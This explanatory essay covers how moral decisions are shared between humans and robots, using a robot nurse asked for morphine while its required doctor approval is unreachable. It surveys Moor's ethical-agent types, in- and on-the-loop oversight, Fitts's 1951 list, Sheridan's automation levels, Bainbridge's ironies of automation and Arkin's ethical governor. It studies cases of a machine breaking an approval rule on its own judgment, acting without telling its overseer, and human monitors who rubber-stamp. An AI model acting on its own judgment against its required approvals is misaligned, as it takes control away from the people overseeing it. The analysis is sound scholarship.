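# Sharing moral decisions between humans and robots: who should decide what, and whether human oversight works as a check

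## What it means to share a moral decision with a machine

A moral decision is a choice that affects someone's welfare, rights or fair treatment and that should be justified to the people it affects. A machine, here, is any robot or software system that selects, recommends or carries out actions, and a robot is a machine with a body. Machines now take part in moral decisions in hospitals, on roads, in welfare offices and in war. A common proposal is to share these decisions, with the machine doing the part it does well and a human doing the rest and watching for the machine's mistakes. Philosophers, roboticists, psychologists and lawyers have studied whether that arrangement makes sense and whether it works.

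Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, opened Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015) with the case of a robot nurse caring for a cancer patient who begs for more morphine. He asks what the robot should do when it needs the supervising doctor's approval and nobody can reach the doctor.

The roboticist Scheutz gives a fuller version of the case in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*. A largely immobile patient wakes at home in excruciating pain and asks a care robot for medication. The robot's goal is to keep the patient's pain low, but it must consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, and the wireless link is down. It can either break the rule or let the patient suffer. Scheutz stipulated that the drug would do no harm, which makes his version easier than Malle's, where the drug is morphine and too much of it can stop a patient's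 breathing.

### The steps of a moral decision

Deciding what a robot should do involves several tasks. The table lists them separately for the morphine case and shows one way to assign them.

| Step | In the morphine case | Who could take it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing what matters morally | The patient is in pain and begging; she has already had some morphine; a rule requires approval | The robot, or a human nurse down the hall |
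| Predicting outcomes | What another dose would do to her pain and her breathing; how long the doctor will be away | The robot, from her dosing record |
| Applying rules | Consult before medicating; relieve pain | The robot |
| Weighing conflicting claims | Her relief against the safety that the approval rule protects | The doctor |
| Choosing | Give the dose, withhold it, give less, or look for another doctor | The doctor |
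| Acting | Releasing the drug | The robot |
| Answering for the choice | Explaining it to the patient, her family and the hospital | The doctor and the hospital |

Other divisions are also possible. The doctor could weigh pain against risk a week in advance and leave a standing order, so that the robot only has to check whether the order covers tonight. Or the robot could do everything up to the choice and present a recommendation.

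Some evidence from people suggests that being good at one of these steps doesn't mean being good at the others. Cunningham (2023) describes a model by the psychologist James Rest in which a well-meaning professional can go wrong in four ways: by missing the moral issue, reasoning badly about it, lacking the motivation to act, or acting ineffectively. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) used the records of 385 dental students to test whether skill in one component goes with skill in the others. The correlations ran from −.08 to .34, so even the most closely related measures shared only about 12 percent of their variance. Unreliable scoring may partly explain the low correlations, since raters of the sensitivity test had disagreed so much that the researchers had 120 portfolios rescored. Still, these figures give little reason to assume that a student who reasons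 well about a dilemma will also notice one, and there is little reason to assume it of a machine either.

Noticing what matters in a situation is easy to overlook because people do it without effort. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who comes across an injured person in the street and notices the injury at once, but not the day of the week. According to *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), no general method exists for machines to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation before applying a norm to them.

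Rules and weighing cause trouble of another sort, and Scheutz shows it by trying to patch a simple robot. The robot starts with the rule "in situation S, do action A". If A is sometimes wrong, the designer can add a list of impermissible actions, Imp, and have the robot refrain from anything on it. But then the robot may do nothing, and doing nothing can be wrong too. So the designer puts inaction on the list where it belongs there, and has the robot pick the best action from what remains:

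Perm(S) = {A : A is applicable in S and A is not in Imp}

In the morphine case this set can be empty, because the list includes both medicating without approval and leaving a patient in agony. The designer might then tell the robot to take the action with the highest utility, the number it uses to rank its options, but that number may not reflect how serious each wrong is. If the designer also includes moral values in the utility, the robot must weigh them against everything else in it. Scheutz imagines a robot that carries a badly wounded person to hospital under one set of energy costs but only calls for help under another, though energy costs should not affect that choice.

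Two families of moral theory underlie the patching. A utilitarian judges acts by their total outcomes. Scientific American traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who saw ethical decisions as "moral arithmetic". A deontological theory judges acts by duties and rights that limit what anyone may do for the sake of good outcomes; Scheutz cites the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin for the slogan that rights trump utility. Neither theory settles the nurse's case by itself. A utilitarian has to count the relief, the risk to breathing, and whatever the hospital loses when its robots start making exceptions to the approval rule, while a deontologist faces conflicting duties.

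*Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), a paper on clashes of this sort, draws on a distinction that the philosopher W. D. Ross made in 1930. The paper separates partial reasons, each resting on one consideration, from the all-things-considered judgment reached by weighing them in context. In Ross's example, someone can keep a promise only by failing to prevent a serious accident. Approval rules and pain are both partial reasons in this sense.

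Engineers have found it easier to start with utilitarian ethics. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, explains in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that his robot internally simulates the consequences of each possible next action, and that he finds it much harder to see how to build a robot on duties or virtues. That seems mostly right, though any programmer can write a crude set of duties as a list of forbidden actions, and the difficulty starts when two of those prohibitions conflict.

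### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

How many of these steps a machine can take depends on the kind of machine. The usual terms come from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who distinguishes four kinds in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007).

An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intends them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the need for slave boys to ride. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically about safety, built into its design. Examples are a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground and a cash machine that checks for funds before it pays out. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles in a way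 that fits the facts. A full ethical agent can make ethical judgments about a wide variety of situations, can often justify them, and has consciousness, intentionality and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

The robot nurse could belong to any of the first three kinds. If it only delivers morphine on a schedule, it is an ethical-impact agent. If it also has a lock that blocks every unapproved dose, it is an implicit ethical agent, and the lock works the same way whether the patient is comfortable or in severe pain. Malle's question arises only if the nurse is an explicit ethical agent, able to weigh the patient's pain against the rule requiring approval.

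Moor says that the difference between implicit and explicit may be one of degree, and Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* adds that one machine can be of more than one kind. Winfield counts his own robot as explicit because it models consequences and chooses between them. Yet he also calls it an "ethical zombie" because fixed harm-minimising rules compel its choices and it cannot justify them afterwards. A stricter reader might class it as implicit.

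In 2007 Moor called explicit ethical robots futuristic, but his definition also covers a machine that acts "as if it had" general principles. Today's large language models arguably meet that definition, because they can write a moral analysis of a dilemma nobody has put to them before. A robot nurse that uses such a model is now plausible, though it would not necessarily be a good nurse.

### Moral situations and moral roles

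Scheutz argues that any ordinary decision can turn into a morally charged one, where every option may harm someone, and concludes that autonomous robots need moral competence. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) object that he conflates being in a morally charged situation with having a moral role in it. For example, a therapy dog in a care home could hurt a frail resident, so its handlers train it to be safe, but no one demands that it reason about ethics. Their other example is Corti, software that relates the breathing and speech patterns of emergency callers to the risk of a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but the human operator makes the decision. They reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for a machine that reasons morally about a situation without human input at that moment, and whose reasoning goes beyond safety.

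By that test, the hospital never gave the robot nurse a moral role, because it told the robot to ask for approval. But the person who does hold the role is unavailable, and if the robot waits, the patient suffers because of a choice somebody made when writing the approval rule, perhaps without considering broken wireless links. Keeping the machine out of the role means that other people make the decision earlier. The Corti example is also less clear-cut than it looks, because an operator who hears a heart-attack warning has relied partly on the software to detect the problem.

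Skill does not settle who should make a decision either. Moor points out that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose a woman's next meal, yet she could justifiably want to choose it herself. He also thinks competence can sometimes be a reason to let a robot decide. The human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina was incompetent, he argues, and a robot that tracked supplies and decided whom to help first might have been fairer and more capable. Researchers still dispute whether machines should have moral roles at all, and machine ethicists, including Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), have published a reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins.

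### In the loop and on the loop

The overseer is the human who can approve, stop or change what the machine proposes or does. Many of the terms for the overseer's role come from the debate about weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 defined weapons with a human in the loop as robots that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human Rights Watch describes a robot with a human on the loop as one supervised by an operator who can override it. A robot with a human out of the loop acts without any human input. Outside war, a human in the loop likewise has to approve an action before the machine takes it, while a human on the loop can intervene once the machine is acting.

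Malle's robot nurse has a human in the loop, which means it needs a doctor's approval to give a dose, and the patient gets nothing when the doctor can't be reached. If the doctor were on the loop instead, the robot would give the dose unless the doctor stopped it, so if the link broke, the dose would go ahead with the doctor unable to stop it. A patient can therefore learn very little from the arrangement's label about whether anyone is actually watching. Human Rights Watch allowed for this by counting a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human on the loop, if the supervision is so limited that the weapon is in effect out of the loop.

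### Two claims, and what could test them

Malle ended his Robohub essay by hoping for "a symbiosis" that combines two ideas: each partner does what it does best, and the other serves as "a reality check".

One claim is that humans and machines have distinct moral strengths. Malle gives three reasons to expect robots to have some. A well-built robot would have no self-interest, anger or fear would not bias it, and it would work in a narrow role with fewer norms to learn. An elder-care robot, for example, could know the norms of a senior home well without knowing those of a kindergarten. The other claim is that the human can catch the machine's mistakes. Malle suggests that either partner might check the other, but laws and hospitals mostly count on the human to check the machine.

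The two claims are in slight tension. If the robot predicts the effect of a dose better than the doctor does, then a doctor who reviews its prediction is checking it against her own less accurate judgment. Her review can still help if she has information that the robot lacks or makes different mistakes. Otherwise it may make the decision worse.

Theory can establish what the claims mean and what they imply. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins showed by argument alone that working in a hospital is not the same as having a moral role. But measuring how often doctors overlook a bad dose requires data.

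Tests can measure how well machines carry out particular steps of a moral decision, and the results depend heavily on the task. Kilov and colleagues had six language models and members of the public analyse moral cases, and lay judges compared the answers in pairs. On twelve published cases, no model did significantly worse than the public on any step. On twelve new cases, which avoided loaded language and included irrelevant detail, three of the six models did worse at identifying what mattered. The researchers had picked the best human answer for each case, which made the human answers harder to beat, and developers have since replaced those models.

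Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found more favorable results with newer models. Philosophers had listed the points a good analysis of each dilemma should cover, and three leading models' free-form analyses scored about 68 to 72 percent against those lists. When Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write such lists, theirs included 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. That is a fairer comparison, but a very small model, Llama 3.2 3B, also reached 81 percent on this task while scoring only 54 percent on free-form analysis. Listing considerations therefore seems much easier than putting them together.

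Output is also limited as evidence of a robot's competence. Moor thought that persuasive justifications for a robot's decisions would be the most convincing proof, but a good imitation of moral reasoning would produce them too. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) discusses the "facsimile problem" raised by Haas and colleagues, that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath.

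Experiments on people can show cause and effect. Researchers can plant errors in a machine's advice, randomly assign participants to work with or without it, and count the errors that end up in their decisions. But mistakes in these studies don't harm patients, and the experimenter decides how often the machine errs, so the results may not apply to a tired doctor approving her ninth recommendation of the night.

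Field records cover decisions that doctors, caseworkers and operators made with real stakes, but they often don't include the right answer. If a doctor approves 99 of a robot's 100 proposals, the robot may be excellent, or she may have stopped reading the proposals.

In four experiments with 2,150 participants, Laakasuo and colleagues tested roughly the reverse of the morphine case: a doctor orders a nurse, human or robot, to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Participants found forced medication less acceptable from the robot than from the human, and they preferred nurses of either kind who respected the patient's refusal. The findings held regardless of how competent the robot seemed, so better engineering alone might not remove the objection. Surveys like these show what people will accept, but not whether their objection is justified.

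## Dividing the work by what each does best

Malle hopes that each partner will do what it does best, an idea engineers have argued over since the early years of air traffic control. They call the problem of deciding which parts of a task go to the human and which to the machine function allocation.

### The 1951 list

In 1950 the US Air Navigation Development Board funded ten psychologists to plan research for the next generation of air traffic control. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University edited their report. Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, compared people with the machines of the day and thought people were better at six things:

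- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part when it matters
- reasoning inductively, from many cases to a general principle
- exercising judgment

They thought machines were better at five:

- responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly
- doing repetitive, routine work
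- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
- reasoning deductively, including calculation
- doing many different things at once

The group had measurements for some entries. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded pilots in the air, disoriented them, and then let them look. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the plane using their instruments, and 1.35 seconds when they could see the ground. The group called other entries "little better than informed opinions" and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Judgment was the vaguest entry. Their example was an experienced controller who handles an emergency he has never seen before by drawing on similar ones.

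Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever the machine does better and leave the rest to the human. The robot nurse would count doses and calculate risks, while the doctor would make the judgments. This rule reflects Malle's first claim, that humans and machines have distinct strengths.

His second claim, that the human can catch the machine's mistakes, gets much less support from the same report. Fitts and colleagues considered four roles for humans in future control towers, and one was to watch an automatic system and take over if it failed. They thought this would often work badly. People with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and some fall asleep. A controller who hasn't followed the traffic in the minutes before an emergency also can't make a sensible decision when it happens. They proposed instead that machines should monitor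 humans. For example, equipment should prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked this way, with people moving the trains along and mostly automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

Not everyone involved agreed with the report's view that humans are poor monitors. The chairman of the committee that submitted it noted in his foreword that readers might question this view, and the report listed it as a hypothesis for researchers to test in power plants and military lookout posts.

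### Levels and stages of automation

The 1951 list assigns each ability to either humans or machines, but most real arrangements fall somewhere in between. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people and computers could jointly control remote undersea vehicles, and introduced a widely used scale of ten levels of automation. At level 1 the human does the whole job. Over the next few levels the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the human approves, and at level 6 it tells the human in time to stop it. At level 7 it acts and always reports what it did, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if it decides the human should know. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

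Malle's nurse works at level 5, with a human in the loop. Putting the doctor on the loop moves the nurse to level 6. Levels 7 to 9 all have the same effect on the patient that night. They differ only in what the doctor finds out, which matters if she has to explain the dose to the family.

A single scale wrongly implies that more automation always means less human control. The patient-controlled morphine pump, which hospitals have used for decades, is a counterexample. A clinician sets the dose and a minimum interval between doses, and the patient presses a button when she wants relief. The pump doesn't deliver another dose until the interval has passed. It is highly automatic, but the patient has more control than if she had to ring for a nurse. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than he expected.

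Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single automation setting with four. They divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting, and let the designer choose a level of automation for each stage. The designer should judge a proposed level first by how it affects the human's performance, and then by how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

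| Stage | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | A human nurse asks about pain and counts breaths | The robot measures breathing and logs pain all night |
| Analysing it | The doctor reads the raw numbers | The robot forecasts what another dose would do |
| Deciding | The doctor chooses, perhaps from a list of options | The robot chooses, and the doctor may hear about it later |
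| Acting | A human nurse gives the injection | The robot releases the drug |

A cautious hospital might choose high automation for the first, second and fourth stages and low automation for the third. Describing the arrangement this way is more informative than saying the doctor is in the loop, because it shows what she has to do and what she relies on the robot for. Experiments in which automation switches on and off during a task give some support to the hospital's choice, since people seem to adapt better when the machine takes over gathering information or carrying out actions than when it takes over analysis and decisions.

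But the stages affect each other. If the robot logs breathing and pain scores but not that the patient is frightened, the doctor will decide about pain and may never consider fear. Because she bases her choice on what the robot recorded, low automation at the decision stage protects her judgment less than it appears to.

### What automation leaves for the human

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published the best-known objection to this way of dividing work in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She argued that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the human, which tends to be the hardest part. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand also loses the skill to do so, but still needs it when something goes wrong and the ordinary methods fail.

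Her argument is relevant to the tension between Malle's two claims, since a company that installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the computer works faster than a person can follow, the operator can judge only whether its results look acceptable.

Suppose the robot nurse handles 95 out of 100 requests under a standing order and calls the doctor for the other five. Those five will come from patients with failing kidneys, unclear pain or conflicting instructions. After a year, the doctor will have seen very few ordinary requests, so when the robot calls in the middle of the night, she will have a weaker sense of what one looks like.

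The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Fitts and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem in 1951, when they warned that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose some skill at flying by hand. Their remedy was to give people active and interesting work. The Federal Aviation Administration still has a rule of this kind. *Automation*, a chapter of its design standard, requires designers to give users an active role through meaningful tasks, however much automation a system has, on the grounds that people can't stay aware of a system passively. Another possible remedy is an intermediate level of automation, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) presents as a way to keep operators involved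 when the usual choice is to give a task wholly to the human or wholly to the machine.

These remedies have drawbacks. A hospital could have the doctor handle every tenth ordinary request herself to keep in practice, but patients then wait longer and lose whatever advantage the robot had. The better the robot is, the more patients lose and the less often anyone will think the doctor needs the practice.

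Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, propose that human supervisors put most of their effort into planning the task and teaching the system the plan beforehand, and into learning from the result afterwards. In Sheridan's account, which they start from, the supervisor also monitors the computer and intervenes when necessary. In their example, an AI secretary for the head of a research group answers letters, books meetings and turns down requests, dozens of items an hour. If the head approved each item, she would gain nothing from having the secretary, and if she looked only at monthly totals, she would miss a breach of confidence. Instead, she writes down rules, values and the conditions under which the system must stop and ask, then inspects the records and revises what she wrote.

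This answers part of Bainbridge's objection, since writing rules and reviewing records are active work. It doesn't help much in rare emergencies, when someone still has to step in. Baum and colleagues also point out that a manager can ask a human assistant "Do you see why this matters?" and learn something from the answer, whereas a conversation with an AI system may not change how it behaves afterwards. So the head of the group has to write down much of what a good human secretary would learn on the job.

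### Whether the division makes sense at all

Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study safety in complex systems, went further in 2002 and rejected the question of who does what. They argued that people and computers don't have fixed strengths and weaknesses that a designer can trade against each other. A machine that takes over a task also creates new tasks, such as setting the machine up, interpreting its output and working out why it did something odd. They recommended that designers instead ask how to make the machine a good team player.

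Having a robot nurse deliver morphine would change several other tasks on the ward. A human nurse who brings the drug also sees the patient's face, straightens the bed and hears that the patient's daughter hasn't called. If the robot brings it, somebody has to make a separate visit to do these things, or they don't get done.

Parasuraman and colleagues had accepted much of this two years earlier. They noted that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and gave that as a reason to choose levels of automation carefully.

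Defenders of Fitts's list reply that an engineer still has to decide whether to automate a function, and that advice about teamwork doesn't answer that question. They also think critics have misread the list. Fitts and colleagues meant it as a general guide, and they mentioned cost, training, maintenance and loss of skill as further considerations. The defenders think the list works best as a simple theory of what designers already do. Designers tend to give machines the routine work and leave people to diagnose, plan and decide, much as the list would predict.

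This seems right as a description, but it gives less support to the proposal to share moral decisions, which is about what designers ought to do. If engineers have usually left judgment to people because they couldn't build a machine that judged, that habit isn't evidence about who should judge once they can build one. In 1962 Fitts himself wrote that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list, and he called the effort trivial and somewhat misleading.

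The comparison itself also poses a problem, which Nehemiah Jordan raised in 1963. To compare a person with a machine at some task, someone has to describe the task precisely enough to measure both. But an engineer who has such a description can usually build a machine to do the task, so the person is no longer needed. To show that its doctors weigh pain against the risk to breathing better than the robot does, a hospital would probably need to state exactly how they do it, and the robot could then apply the same formula faster.

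### A design that checks in several directions

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, worked out a division of moral labour in much more detail in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). The philosopher Colin Allen, in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, called it the first book to give a design specification for robots that can use lethal force. Arkin hoped such robots would obey the laws of war more reliably than frightened or angry soldiers.

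Before the mission, a component of his architecture called the responsibility advisor shows the operator what they are about to authorise and has them explicitly accept responsibility for it. During the mission, the robot's ordinary control system perceives its surroundings and proposes actions. When it proposes lethal force, another component, the ethical governor, checks the proposal before the weapon can fire.

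The governor works with two sets of constraints. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, and obligations come from the orders and rules of engagement for the mission. The robot may fire only if the action breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation calls for it:

Fire is permitted if and only if (no prohibition applies) and (at least one obligation applies)

If a target passes this test, the governor then estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon and an aiming point that would reduce it. If the harm would still be out of proportion to the military value, the robot holds fire. Arkin's group tested the governor in a simulation based on a real case from 2006, when American forces watched a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and held fire because their rules barred attacks on cemeteries. In the simulation, the governor also blocked the attack.

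Arkin's robot can always hold fire, so it never runs out of permitted actions, as Scheutz's simple robot could. Holding fire works as a default because a robot doesn't have to protect its own life and can wait until it is more certain. The nurse has no such default, since withholding morphine is one of the two wrongs in question. Even in war, holding fire can do harm, because it may leave the people the robot was sent to defend without help.

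The operator can override the governor, either to stop an attack it would allow or to permit one it has refused. In the second case, the responsibility advisor shows him which constraints forbid the attack, and the system records his decision. Another component, the ethical adaptor, reviews the results afterwards. If the robot has caused more harm than predicted, a number that Arkin called guilt goes up, and the robot loses the use of some weapons for the rest of the mission.

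Arkin also proposed that robots serving alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's behavior on the battlefield and report violations. He thought that their presence alone might reduce abuses. Robots could also report abuses that soldiers often keep quiet about to protect their friends. But soldiers who know the robot is reporting on them may stop trusting it or leave it behind, and its reports help only if a commander acts on them.

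So the design contains at least four checks. The governor checks the robot's own targeting, the operator checks the governor, the responsibility advisor checks the operator, and the robot checks the soldiers around it. Humans and robots can therefore each serve as Malle's "reality check" on the other. Fitts and colleagues had suggested something similar when they wanted equipment to stop controllers from breaking basic safety rules.

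The checks have different strengths, however. A machine is good at checking a person's actions against a written rule, because it doesn't get tired and can check every action. A person is better at noticing that a rule doesn't fit or that the facts are wrong. The governor depends on the robot's perception, so if the robot mistakes a farmer with a shovel for a fighter with a rifle, the governor will apply every rule correctly but treat the farmer as a fighter. An operator who sees the same picture with the same label may not do any better.

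Allen calls a machine's morality operational when its designers have settled in advance which actions are acceptable, an approach that works in closed settings with few options. He calls it functional when the machine can detect ethically relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly. The governor's rules are operational, since lawyers and commanders wrote them beforehand. Deciding whether a particular person falls under a rule is harder and closer to functional morality.

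### The list in 2026, and the question of authority

A group repeating the 1951 exercise today would have to change most of the human column. Electronic detectors can now register single particles of light, so the eye no longer has an advantage with faint signals. Software outperforms people on some tests of face recognition and lip-reading. Computers can store a patient's lifetime of records and find the relevant line in seconds. No machine could reason inductively in 1951, but machine learning now consists largely of drawing general patterns from examples. On improvisation, Baum and colleagues describe AI agents that break a goal into smaller ones, use tools and choose their own steps with little supervision.

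Judgment is harder to assign to either humans or robots. In the 1951 sense, it was roughly the ability to apply past cases to a new one. The language models that Kilov and colleagues and Zhu and Lazar tested do something similar, at least in writing.

Some of the machine column would also have to change. Fitts and colleagues could count on a machine to do a routine task the same way each time, but a language model may answer the same question differently when asked again. It can also make mistakes in a chain of deductions that an ordinary program would get right. It is also harder to erase information completely, since developers have no easy way to remove one fact from a trained model without disturbing others. A robot nurse built on such a model might understand what the patient says better than its predecessors did, but be less reliable at staying within dose limits. The sensible remedy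 is a separate, much simpler program that blocks any dose above a fixed limit.

If abilities alone decided who should be in charge, authority would have to move every time the list of what humans and robots do better changed. There are several reasons it shouldn't, one of which is that "better" needs a standard. Air traffic control had two that almost everyone accepted, safety and efficiency, but Fitts and colleagues still had trouble measuring them. In a hospital, how much risk to a patient's breathing is acceptable to relieve pain is part of the decision itself, so the hospital can't use an agreed answer to choose who decides.

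Fitts and colleagues also proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, as close as possible to the source of the information. Pilots should make decisions about their own aircraft, and controllers about the flow of traffic. In the morphine case, this rule favours the patient or the robot over the doctor. The patient knows most about her pain and the robot knows most about her doses, while the doctor is somewhere else and can't answer the call. Hospitals give the decision to the doctor anyway, partly because she is trained to combine the two kinds of knowledge and partly because she could lose her licence and can explain herself to the family. Only the first reason is an ability that belongs on Fitts's list. Like Moor's diner, the patient also has her own claim to decide, which doesn't depend on how much pharmacology she knows.

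Engineers treat the choice of which functions a computer takes over as separate from the choice of who can order the change. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* makes this distinction for systems that shift tasks between human and computer during the work. The authority to order a shift can belong to the human, to the computer, or to both, with each proposing changes that the other approves. Each choice affects performance independently of the other.

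Many hospital infusion pumps make the same separation with two kinds of dose limit. Above a soft limit, the pump warns the nurse, who can confirm the dose and continue. Above a hard limit, the pump won't deliver the dose. The pump is equally good at comparing the dose with either limit, but the hospital has decided that bedside staff may override only the soft one.

Factories still divide work in a way that resembles Fitts's older formula. In *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch (2023) describe current designs that combine human flexibility with robot precision. They use a scale with four levels of closeness, from separate work zones to joint work with direct physical contact. At the closest level, the robot and the worker share responsibility equally for carrying out the task. But Eich and colleagues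 add that a robot can't deliberately take responsibility as a person can, so the final responsibility for decisions stays with the worker. The worker may also feel less in control the more closely the two work together.

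## Arguments for and against trusting machine moral judgment

A hospital that lets a robot share in moral decisions has to decide how far to trust the robot's judgment. Trusting it means acting on its verdict without working out the answer again. Some philosophers think machines could come to deserve more of this trust than people do. Others think people should keep some moral decisions away from machines, however well they perform.

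### Machines don't tire, panic or seek revenge

The most familiar argument for trusting machines, which Malle drew on, compares them with people at their worst:

1. People often do wrong because they are tired, frightened, angry or self-interested.
2. Machines have none of these weaknesses.
3. So machines would do wrong less often than people.

Some of the best evidence for the first premise comes from war. Arkin based much of his case for ethical military robots on a US Army medical study from the Iraq War. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, troops admitted to a shocking number of war crimes, had seen others that nobody reported, and often didn't know what counted as a war crime. Even an imperfect robot would be an improvement if it behaved better than the average soldier.

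But the premises show only that machines would avoid some kinds of wrongdoing, and machines may be prone to others. The computer scientist Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, gives an example from the film *Robot & Frank*. An eldercare robot is told to keep a retired jewel thief active and healthy, so it helps him go back to stealing. The robot is following its instructions, without greed or anger. The philosopher Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, objects that the argument also ignores algorithmic bias, the tendency of some software to treat one group worse than another. To find out whether a machine does wrong less often than a person, someone has to count all its mistakes, including those a person would never make.

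Emotions can also help people make moral judgments. A nurse who feels for a patient may notice that the patient is frightened as well as in pain. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that some philosophers consider emotion necessary for moral judgment, in which case a machine without emotions would judge badly. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, think emotions matter because of the jobs they do. Disgust, for example, began as a defence against poisons and parasites and now also alerts people to what they see as moral violations. Giubilini and Savulescu expect software to do such jobs better than emotions do, and without the prejudice. Misselhorn agrees that engineers can model some of what emotions do, but doubts that anyone can model the consciousness that moral emotions involve. For the frightened patient,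 it matters more whether the robot notices her fear, which a hospital can test.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, add an argument from speed. A driver who must suddenly either hit a tree and die or hit a child will act on instinct, while a self-driving car may have time to weigh the moral considerations. They conclude that the car could act better than the driver. Whether it would depends on how it is programmed. If the manufacturer programmed the car to protect its passenger at any cost, it would hit the child even if it had time to calculate.

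### Consistency, and errors that repeat

Fairness requires treating like cases alike, which people often fail to do. Giubilini and Savulescu note that outbreaks of bubonic plague in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although they caused more illness and death. Software that applied one standard to all four diseases would at least expose the difference in treatment, and someone would then have to justify or end it.

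Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue, however, that consistency benefits the public only if people know the moral truth in advance, which they usually don't. That goes a little too far, since a patient may reasonably prefer an imperfect rule that applies to everyone over a decision that depends on the mood of whichever doctor is on duty. But a robot nurse built on a language model might not be consistent, since its answers to the same question can vary.

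A consistent machine also repeats its mistakes. Kuipers suggests that once one robot has acquired moral expertise through experience, engineers might copy that expertise into similar robots, which can't be done with people. Copying would also spread any error to every hospital that bought the robot.

A simple calculation shows what difference this makes. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance of misjudging a certain kind of patient, say one with failing kidneys. If 1,000 such patients each see a different doctor, and the doctors err independently, about 20 patients will suffer. If all 1,000 depend on copies of one robot, and there is a 2 percent chance that its software has this flaw, then most likely nobody suffers, but there is a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The expected number of victims is 20 in both cases:

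0.02 × 1,000 = 20

Repeating the same flaw in every copy of a robot doesn't increase the average harm, but it makes a disaster possible. It also makes a second opinion from another copy useless, because that copy will give the same answer. But the manufacturer can correct every copy once someone finds the flaw, while retraining 1,000 doctors would take years. Doctors also aren't fully independent, since many learned from the same textbooks. The risk of a shared flaw is a good reason for hospitals not to depend on a single system, but it isn't a reason to prefer human judgment in general.

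### An artificial ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu base a more ambitious argument on a 1952 theory by the philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth held that a moral statement is one to which an ideal observer would react in a certain way, for example with approval. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture them all at once. It is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. No such person exists, but if a judgment deserves more trust the closer its maker comes to this ideal, and software can come closer than people can, then people should judge better with the software's help.

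A user of their "artificial moral advisor" would first enter her values directly or answer questions about what she thinks is right in various situations. The advisor would then gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit those values. Someone who cares about animal welfare could use it to choose where to eat, as people can already do with an app from the Humane Eating Project in the United States. The advisor could also remind her that her partner wants fair trade food.

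This brings the user closer to Firth's observer in knowledge and reasoning, but not in values, which are still her own. The advice always amounts to "if these are your principles, you ought to do this", so a cruel person would get well-informed but cruel advice. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that a panel of moral experts build in basic limits, such as never recommending killing or stealing. They accept that these limits would make the advisor unreliable in the rare cases where killing or stealing might be right. Giving a dose of morphine that could stop a patient's breathing comes close to the limit on killing, so the advisor might be least useful to the doctor when she most needs advice.

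Giubilini and Savulescu also see a benefit in advice the user doesn't like. A committed utilitarian might learn that she should give half her income to charity. She could give a third instead, or decide she isn't a utilitarian after all. Such adjustments aim at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles fit her judgments about particular cases. But she evaluates the advice using the same values that produced it, and Giubilini and Savulescu admit that this limits how well the advisor can help her correct those values.

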